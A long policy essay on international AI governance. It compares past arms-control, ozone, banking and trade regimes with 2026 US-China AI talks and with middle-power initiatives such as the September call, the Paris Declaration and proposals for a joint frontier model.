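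The cases also differ in ways that could explain both the order in which states joined and how well the agreements worked. In 1963 three governments could resolve most of the atmospheric testing problem, and a dozen countries accounted for 90 per cent of international banking. States may start with a small group because that group controls the activity, and the agreement may succeed for the same reason. AI compute is at least as concentrated, which is mildly encouraging for starting small. Most of the agreements also followed a shock, such as the Cuban missile crisis, India's nuclear test or the loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the shock might have led to an agreement even if states had followed a different order.

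Verifying these agreements was often easier than verifying an AI agreement would be. Governments could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad, tariffs are public, and relatively few factories made CFCs. Chemical weapons required inspections inside military and industrial sites, and the two superpowers never agreed bilaterally on all the details of those inspections. AI is probably closest to the chemical case. Foreign governments can find a large data centre, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

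Under several of these regimes, states also had a substitute for what they gave up. The nuclear powers could test underground, armies could use conventional weapons, and manufacturers could buy other refrigerants. A government that agrees not to build a frontier model has only weaker models to use instead. The nearest parallel may be the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many of whose members relied on an ally's protection instead of building a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan had no comparable guarantee and stayed out. Finding a substitute is less of a problem for agreements on safety testing, because a developer that tests a model can usually still sell it.

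The times in the table run from the first agreement or talks among the founders, since earlier discussions often have no clear beginning.

| Regime | Who agreed first | What drew in the rest | How long it took | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: test ban | US and USSR on the hotline, then both with Britain on tests | Low cost for states with no weapons to test | Four months from the hotline agreement to the treaty's entry into force | France and China refused; testing moved underground |
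| Nuclear: non-proliferation | US and USSR on a joint draft; seven suppliers after 1974 | Peaceful technology, a disarmament promise and allies' protection | Under three years from the joint draft to entry into force; France and China took 25 | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea left |
| Chemical weapons | US and USSR | Limits on trade with outsiders; the founders gave up their reserve | Under eight years from the data exchange to the convention's entry into force | The 1990 deal never took effect; destruction ran late; Syria broke the ban |
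| Ozone | A few states that had already restricted spray cans, then 24 countries and the European Community | Limits on trade with outsiders, extra time, and a fund for poorer states | Under four years from the Vienna Convention to the protocol's entry into force; 24 to include every UN member | Smuggling, late compliance by Russia, new CFC-11 emissions |
| Banking | US and Britain | Access to New York and London, a concession to Japan, reputation | Eighteen months to the Basel Accord; over 100 countries by the late 1990s | Crude risk classes and uneven enforcement |
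| Trade: information technology | Canada, the EU, Japan and the US | Access to large markets, lobbying by leaders, more time for some tariff cuts | Fourteen months from the first talks to 92 per cent of trade | An earlier attempt; slow updates to the product list |
| Trade: e-commerce | A self-selected group, 66 members by March 2026 | Common digital rules and no duties on transmissions between parties | Nearly eight years since the announcement, and not yet in force | Two requests for formal adoption |

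## What can two states settle alone, and should the United States and China go first?

The nuclear and chemical weapons regimes both drew on earlier dealings between two rivals. The United States and China have begun similar dealings on AI, but by early December 2026 they had published no text requiring either to give anything up.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither government gave up much by promising this, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision,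 but both put it in writing.

In May 2026, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute.

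The governments' September announcements were more modest. China's commerce ministry confirmed that their trade negotiators had held a first dialogue on AI during a round of economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

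The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and Trump told reporters that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI.

For September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. For November, the American account consists of spoken remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua's report of the meeting.

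| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Dialogue (September) | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI"; next exchange "by November 2026" | Views on "AI-related risks and benefits"; next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
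| Military decisions (November) | Humans always involved; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
| Guardrails (November) | "some joint guardrails, the two of us" | Xi: closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The September accounts differ mainly over the name, but neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As things stand, either government could keep quiet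 about an embarrassing failure without breaking a promise.

The November accounts differ more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent also described two different rules, saying at one point that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second.

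TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the rule would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Either version of Bessent's rule would allow an officer to approve every recommendation within seconds.

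Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and during the same trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposites. Trump's positions are compatible if he means guardrails the two countries negotiate with each other, but he has not said so.

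UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published a result by 4 December. The G20 summit in Miami will take place on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), and Trump and Xi may meet there for the fourth time this year.

### Do the two hold enough of the capability?

The case for letting the United States and China go first assumes that together they hold most of the world's AI capability, that two parties bargain faster than many, and that other states will follow.

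Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026 supports the first premise, putting the two countries' share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at about 82 per cent. Xi used the same idea as a diplomatic argument at the White House in September, saying that the two leading AI nations have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage the technology (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*).

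Trust is also easier with fewer parties. In the earlier example of a danger that any one state could cause, each state needs about 89 per cent confidence in every other when there are ten states, but only 33 per cent when there are two.

That calculation holds only if nobody else can cause the harm. The United States and China could do much alone to prevent a military accident between them, or a reckless race to train the largest models. But an attacker could use an openly published model from anywhere, so a protocol to keep models away from terrorists would need the help of every state whose developers release model weights. Limits on making chips would need the cooperation of Taiwan, whose companies produce the chips, and the Netherlands, whose companies produce the machines that print them.

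The two countries' shares of compute are also very unequal, with the United States having received about seven times as much as China. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that a country in the lead does not open its work to others (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He may be overstating the lead, but his belief shapes the American position. Two countries can hold nearly all of a capability between them and still have little to agree on if the one ahead thinks any limit would mainly help the other catch up.

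### Do two parties bargain faster?

Two governments need only each other's consent, and they can keep their offers secret more easily than a large conference can. Yet the first formal US-China talks on AI took place two and a half years ago, and the two sides still have no incident channel publicly known to work. By comparison, Washington and Moscow opened their hotline ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and five governments negotiated the MALIAT aviation agreement in three days.

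Part of the delay came from a change of American president, but the comparison suggests that the number of parties matters less than how much they already agree on. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said of the Shenzhen meeting that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy could build trust (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

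Two-party talks are also more exposed than larger groups to quarrels over other subjects, because there are no other members to carry on working while the two sides quarrel. The US-China AI dialogue runs inside the trade consultations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including through rented computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

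Another weakness is that the talks now depend on a personal friendship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has about two years left in office. Officials could protect some of the progress by agreeing on definitions, contact points and regular exercises, which their successors could keep using more easily than a verbal understanding between presidents.

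### Does either side have a reason to offer acceptable terms?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to propose terms that the others could accept. He wrote before the deals of 2026, which are a partial test of his argument.

Leicht begins with the United States, without which he thinks most agreements would be a farce. It builds most of the leading models and controls much of the supply chain. If Americans wanted to change how companies develop AI, they could mostly do so through their own federal and state institutions. He says Washington has no regulatory standard it wants to export. Instead, it wants other countries to help with matters such as manufacturing, military bases and export controls, but it has become unwilling to make even small concessions to its allies in return.

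China could propose an agreement, but Leicht expects it to fail without equally strong American backing. Washington would distrust any country that joined a Chinese initiative, and few countries want to risk their access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage of their own, and the leading states may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

Leicht also thinks that checking compliance would require both powers to reveal too much. Inspectors might need access to a model's trained weights, details of its training, or records of chip imports, including smuggled chips in China's case. Even reporting how much compute a model used could reveal something its developer wants to hide. Engineers have made such verification more feasible, but he doubts that two suspicious governments would trust it.

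Suppose, for example, that a limit on training would make the United States and China each safer by an amount worth 10. The limit would also set the United States back 14, because it has a lead to lose, and China 4. The United States would refuse because it would end up 4 worse off. But China would be 6 better off, so it could add a concession worth 5 on another subject, such as mineral exports, and both would then gain 1. If inspections set each side back another 2, the United States would be 6 worse off and China only 4 better off before any concession, so no concession could satisfy both.

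A state with no incentive to accept a limit on AI alone might therefore still accept one as part of a wider deal, and holding the AI dialogue inside the trade talks makes such a deal easier to arrange. But the deal can still fail if verification is too expensive or intrusive. Cheaper and less intrusive inspection is therefore more valuable than another draft treaty, at least for agreements that need inspection.

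The 2026 record fits much of Leicht's argument. Nothing the two governments have announced requires access to weights, disclosure of training runs or a limit on compute. However, Leicht was too quick to conclude that the United States needs nothing on AI from other countries. Congress cannot regulate laboratories in China, and Bessent wants prompt warnings of serious incidents involving Chinese models. He says attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks.

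The argument is also less complete on China, because Leicht says he is not an expert on the country and leaves its internal incentives aside. Xi has repeatedly asked for more coordination on safety. Trump says this is because China wants to stop American progress, and a country that is behind would gain from a limit that slowed the leader. That would give China a reason to offer terms, though not necessarily ones the United States would accept.

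Leicht expects governments to make narrow deals after a shock, when their interests suddenly align. His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain accepted once it could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Trump's announcement of guardrails partly fits this pattern, because it came amid growing technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ. But the category is broad, since almost any agreement follows some alarming event, and Leicht counts the Iran deal as a response to a shock even though he accepts that its purpose was to prevent a danger.

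His practical advice is sound even if his forecast is too gloomy. He wants experts to prepare short, separable clauses so that leaders in a crisis can adopt some without accepting the rest. A definition of a serious AI incident would be an obvious first clause. GCSP's article suggests a definition that includes the theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control, and a reporting window of about 72 hours.

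Governments could also promise each other things they already want from developers at home. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. They have some common ground, since Chinese standards favour testing before release and Trump signed an order in June for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to systems. But the American scheme would be a weak basis for a promise to China, because companies could leave it.

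### Will others follow, and should they have to?

Other states have practical reasons to accept rules that both the United States and China endorse. Most depend on one of the two for chips or models, and joint backing would remove the fear that following one would offend the other. Foreign regulators adopted the Anglo-American standard for bank capital because they were similarly dependent.

But Aghion and colleagues' model implies that outsiders who already benefit from a safety deal need a better offer to join it. The founders would then need a club good, meaning a benefit reserved for members, such as access to compute. Neither has offered to share one through their dialogue.

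Another objection, one of principle, is that other states would have to live under rules they did not write. India has still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose main draft came from the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers gave up their planned reserve of chemical weapons because other governments objected.

AI could produce the same quarrel. According to GCSP's article, India and many developing countries judge AI rules partly by who gets access to advanced models and on what conditions. A US-Chinese pact to keep such models from "rogue actors" would let two governments decide who counts as rogue, and it might also protect their own companies from competitors in other countries. Other governments could reasonably suspect this even if both states were sincerely worried about terrorism.

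The article argues that the major powers nevertheless agree on four dangers: cyber escalation, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It overstates the agreement, since DNA India reports that Trump has called warnings of catastrophic AI risk a "hoax". Even if states did agree on the dangers, they would still argue over who must bear the burden of preventing them.

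These objections apply much less to promises that concern only the United States and China. Japan or Brazil has little reason to complain if the two warn each other of accidents or keep humans in charge of their own weapons. The two should probably go first on those subjects, because waiting for other states would delay a benefit without making the rules fairer. They could still tell other states about serious incidents that affect those states. If a rule depends on other countries' restraint, those countries should join the negotiations before the two settle the text.

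It is unclear whether Washington wants other states to follow. Trump's phrase "the two of us" and his hostility to global rules suggest that it does not. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited unnamed sources who said the United States had hollowed out the G20 summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for another meeting with Xi. If so, bilateral talks may be replacing wider ones rather than preparing for them.

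### Deals between unequal partners

Most pairs of states are unlike the United States and China. One state may build AI models and own data centres while the other mainly buys access to them. Such partners often negotiate trade agreements anyway, and *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) proposes using those agreements to make rules for AI.

Governments have done little of this so far. The China-Mauritius agreement of 2019 mentioned AI only in passing. The Australia-Singapore digital economy agreement of 2020 was the first with a separate article on it. By late 2025, Kushe and Mugdha had found only 18 agreements with some provision for AI, and they cite a World Trade Organization estimate that 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements mention it explicitly. Most of these clauses say that the parties "shall endeavour" to cooperate, which a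 government can satisfy by holding a meeting.

The digital chapters of trade agreements often contain firmer rules that also affect AI. They may let companies move data across borders, or bar governments from requiring them to store it locally. Many also bar governments from requiring foreign firms to hand over source code as a condition of selling mass-market software. That protects trade secrets, but a company might also cite it to resist a safety regulator's request to look inside a model. Kushe and Mugdha want future agreements to state that such clauses do not prevent a government from requiring information about security and resilience. A safety regulator would probably need the exception to cover dangerous capabilities too.

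Their other proposals would give a trade agreement many of the functions of an AI treaty. The parties would define terms such as "high-risk AI system" in an annex, which a joint committee could update without renegotiating the whole agreement. The "shall endeavour" clauses would have to become binding by set dates. The parties would notify each other of safety incidents and share audit logs for high-risk systems. The richer partner would give the other access to good datasets and, as far as possible, to computing power.

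Trade agreements have several advantages for this purpose. They usually bind the parties, and many include a procedure for settling disputes. They also let a government exchange an AI commitment for something unrelated, such as a lower tariff on beef, which matters when the other side has no AI of its own to offer. Two states can also start without waiting for a worldwide consensus. But a larger group can try to go ahead by itself too, as the WTO's e-commerce group is doing, so Kushe and Mugdha go too far when they call trade agreements the only viable way to harmonise AI rules.

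A binding text also protects a small partner less than a large one. Under WTO rules, an injured country's usual remedy is to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was far too little to change American policy. A small country that had built its hospitals' software on a foreign model would have just as little leverage if the supplier's government cut off access. It would do better to negotiate a long notice period, or a copy of the model that it could run itself, than to rely on a right to retaliate.

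The larger partner also usually writes the first draft. This can be efficient, as the spread of the Open Skies text showed, but it can make one country's commercial preferences the common rule. A government that needs chips may accept a ban on inspecting source code years before it has staff who understand what it gave up.

The number of possible bilateral agreements also grows quickly as more states take part. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 18,528 for the 193 members of the United Nations. Most of those pairs will never need an AI agreement, but even a small fraction of them could produce hundreds of texts.

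Separate agreements could easily conflict. A model might count as high-risk under one agreement because hospitals use it, while another agreement classifies models only by training compute. The same product would then need a safety file in one market but not in another. A government could also promise one partner that it will never ask for source code and promise another that it will inspect dangerous models thoroughly. If a company from the first partner's country released a dangerous model, the government might be unable to keep both promises.

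Kushe and Mugdha hope that trade agreements will serve as experiments from which states can later build common rules. The history of aviation agreements gives only moderate support for this, since states copied the Bermuda agreement for decades and ended up with mostly restrictive deals. States that want the AI chapters of their trade agreements to converge would be wise to use the same definitions from the start, even where they cannot yet agree on the same duties.

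## What can a club achieve without both leading powers?

Governments that are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing will still be affected by the results. Since September 2026, groups of them have signed two statements on frontier AI. Several writers want them to go further, either by setting conditions for selling AI in their countries or by building their own model. Most of these proposals concern "middle powers", a loose term for states such as Canada, Japan, India and Brazil that rank below the two leading powers but have some influence.

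### What the other states have to bargain with

Countries other than the United States and China have little AI strength by the usual measures. The two powers hold most of the compute, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, while all other countries together released 13, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*.

The United States and China produce a little over 40 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, so all other states together are a bigger market than the two combined. Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (February 2026) argued that this collective weight is enough to enforce standards. But these states have that weight only if their governments act together, and the United States probably accounts for a larger share of AI spending than of world output.

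Some of them also make things that AI developers cannot do without. Besides the chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that print them, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI chips. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that such chokepoints are valuable in almost any future. Using one as leverage is risky, because the countries that hold them also depend on the leading powers. For example, the Dutch manufacturer ASML gets the light source for its most advanced machines from a factory in San Diego.

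Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* says the two countries control nearly 70 per cent of top-tier researchers. Both can be true, because the first figure includes people from other countries who work in the United States or China, such as a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years. That figure measures how many researchers a club could try to recruit, and most of them would have to move.

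Britain and Japan also have AI security or safety institutes. The institutes' expertise is hard to copy quickly, but they need developers to give them access to models.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Eight of the countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, belong to the EU. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

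They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

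The first request is odd, since only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories could do so at home without waiting for anyone. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It also does not propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, complained that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against the companies now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

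Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of that agency in 1957. The United States and China, however, stayed out of the September statement, as did Britain, France, Japan and India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Other leaders have since endorsed it, and by the end of October it had more than 30 names.

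Britain, France and Japan signed a different text seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron convened governments and companies on 9 November, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. Five of the states had also signed the September text. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The declaration remained open to other signatories.

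In Paris, the developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

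The commitments on incidents are weaker, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Dutch version of the declaration includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out.

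The Paris Declaration still has one advantage over the September statement. The United States did not sign it, but three of the most important American AI companies did. If governments later write its commitments into law, those companies will find it harder to call them unreasonable.

### A treaty that may not yet bind anyone

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the most formal legal agreement. Its 46 member states negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States (TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). They adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Signatories from outside Europe include the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. Armenia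 signed in January 2026 (Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026)).

The convention, often called the first binding treaty on AI, may not yet be in force. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, it was still short of that number. In March 2026 the European Parliament approved the EU's ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

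The convention also has large exemptions. It covers public bodies and companies acting for them, but for other companies each state may either apply the convention's rules or take other measures. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt, so a developer could train and test a dangerous model largely outside the convention.

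The United States and a few other participants reportedly pushed for the flexibility on private companies. The United States signed in return, but the current administration has shown little interest in ratifying. That is a poor outcome for the other signatories, and it illustrates how a club can weaken its commitments to attract a leading power and still fail to bring it in.

### Making access to the market conditional

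Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a firmer arrangement in an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to set common conditions for entering their markets. Developers would have to test models before release and undergo independent audits. Members would share testing facilities, strengthen their research institutes and set up a common incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a joint position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

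Part of LaForge and Orr's plan already exists in the EU, whose rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. But the EU relies heavily on developers to evaluate their own models, so LaForge and Orr's plan is stricter as well as wider.

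Countries have more leverage over a developer when they act together. Suppose a developer would earn 2 from selling a new model in each of ten countries, and a safety test costs it 6. If only one country demands the test, the developer does better to leave that country. If all ten demand it and accept the same result, the developer pays 6 to earn 20, so it does better to take the test. If each demanded its own test, the developer would again pay 6 for every 2 it earned, so the members need to agree on a common test as well as demand testing together.

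The developer could instead keep selling its previous model. If that would earn it 16 from the ten countries, the new model is worth only 4 more, and the developer will not pay 6 to test it. If customers care so much about having the best model that the old one would earn only 8, the new one is worth 12 more, and the developer will pay for the test. In that case, it would still pay if the club lost four members, but not if it lost six.

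Governments outside the two leading powers have had mixed results when regulating American developers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About four weeks later it restored the service with added privacy information and age checks. A medium-sized country had got the leading developer to make changes, though they were easy to make. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. Europeans had to do without the models, and Meta seems to have suffered little.

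The developer's home government may also intervene. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In June 2026, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount, his administration told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had announced that it would extend Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. A club gains no leverage by threatening to exclude a model while the model's home government forbids its export.

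In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who also doubts US-Chinese agreements, calls the pursuit of leverage by middle powers unrealistic. He wants safety advocates there to work on how people use AI in their own countries. He accepts that rules on market entry do not legally regulate development, but thinks the distinction matters little in practice because developers strongly want access to large markets and cannot feasibly build a separate product for each one.

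That is partly an argument for the club, because if developers cannot afford separate products, a safety change they make for Europe or India will reach American users too. But outsiders then get safer models without risking any delay themselves, which is the free-rider problem again. Leicht's stronger point is that a small country with a dozen AI specialists in government may achieve more by protecting its hospitals from cyberattacks than by drafting conditions for companies in California.

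### Building a model together

In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies train frontier models jointly. They do not name the founding members. Any state could be a candidate if it has substantial talent, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone.

They argue that states should share the cost of training because it is large and does not depend on how many people use the model. Each member could then run the finished model in its own data centres, so its citizens' data would not have to leave the country. Their cost projections, in billions of dollars, extend recent trends and are for one training run and one computing cluster.

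| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

A programme would cost far more than a single run, because developers train many models and most experiments fail. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that the data behind these figures are unreliable, and they cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Leicht estimates that a project by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. He expects that cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to another summary, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. He regards the project as a last resort in case the United States restricts access.

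Leicht's figure comes to $125 billion a year, roughly a third of 1 per cent of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. Those countries could afford that, but the roughly €20 billion the EU has committed to AI computing, which the blueprint counts as a foundation, is a small fraction of the sum. The five large European centres mentioned in the blueprint would each have at least 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. If each chip matched an Nvidia H100, their combined minimum of 500,000 would be about 3 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

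The blueprint answers that success does not depend only on money. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the leading models while spending less, and a public project could concentrate on reliability, which banks and hospitals might value more than the highest benchmark score. This argument is plausible for a useful model but less convincing for a frontier model, since the leading developers can adopt cheaper methods too and still have more chips.

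The blueprint recommends a few core research sites instead of one in every country. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might receive rights to the model in proportion to what they gave. Some states could join solely as research partners. Governments would supervise the project, but its managers would be free to make quick decisions. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

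The proposed precedents are a mixed group that includes Airbus, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and do not expect to begin research operations until 2034, partly because they divided the manufacturing among themselves. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid such delays, but a government that pays billions will probably want a data centre in return.

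The biggest weakness is hardware. According to the blueprint's notes, computing power in practice means American chips, and its European figures assume continued access to them. The United States could therefore stop the project, which is meant to reduce dependence on it, by banning chip exports. Members would have to buy the chips before becoming a serious competitor, or use their own chokepoints to deter a ban.

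Another objection is that if any one developer could cause a disaster, a new frontier developer adds to the risk, however good its intentions. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would improve standards elsewhere by competing for researchers who care about them. It might, but Anthropic and OpenAI also promised responsible development before joining the race.

Even a project that fell short would leave its members with trained staff, good datasets and a better understanding of how frontier models work. These would also help them test other people's models, so a club could begin with shared testing and decide later whether to build its own model.

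### How much depends on the gap

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. They think nobody can predict either well, and they combine the two into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

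In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and motive to restrict its best models. Customers want those models badly, and a developer would gladly submit to a test to sell to them, but its government may not allow the sale. Conditions on market access therefore lose much of their force, and a position in the chip supply chain becomes more valuable. A joint model would be most valuable in this world but also hardest to build.

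If the gap between open models and the leading closed ones is small, members can refuse an untested model without losing much, because they can switch to an open one. *Digital swing states* recommends threatening to switch in order to get better terms from the superpowers. But the developer also loses less by staying out of the club's market, and dangerous abilities may be available in open models that anyone can download without permission. The club's rules would therefore be easier to enforce but less useful, and a joint frontier model would hardly be worth its cost.

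Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. For most governments, that would mean having more than one supplier and being able to reject a bad offer. They can pursue this more modest aim in any of the four scenarios, and it is much cheaper than catching up.

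### Would the members stay together?

Middle powers have little in common except their rank. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that they will form shifting groups for different projects instead of a united front, and warns that both superpowers may try to obstruct these groups. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite, but Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that the response has been patchy, with Brazil, South Africa and India questioning Canada's authority to lead.

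Many of these states also want to stay close to a superpower. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) cites OpenAI's offer of nationwide access to its chatbot in the Emirates as an example of what alignment can bring. A government with such an offer has something to lose by excluding OpenAI's next model. But Chatham House adds that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Episodes like the American cut-off in June, which came soon after Chatham House wrote this or at about the same time, probably build more support for the club than speeches do.

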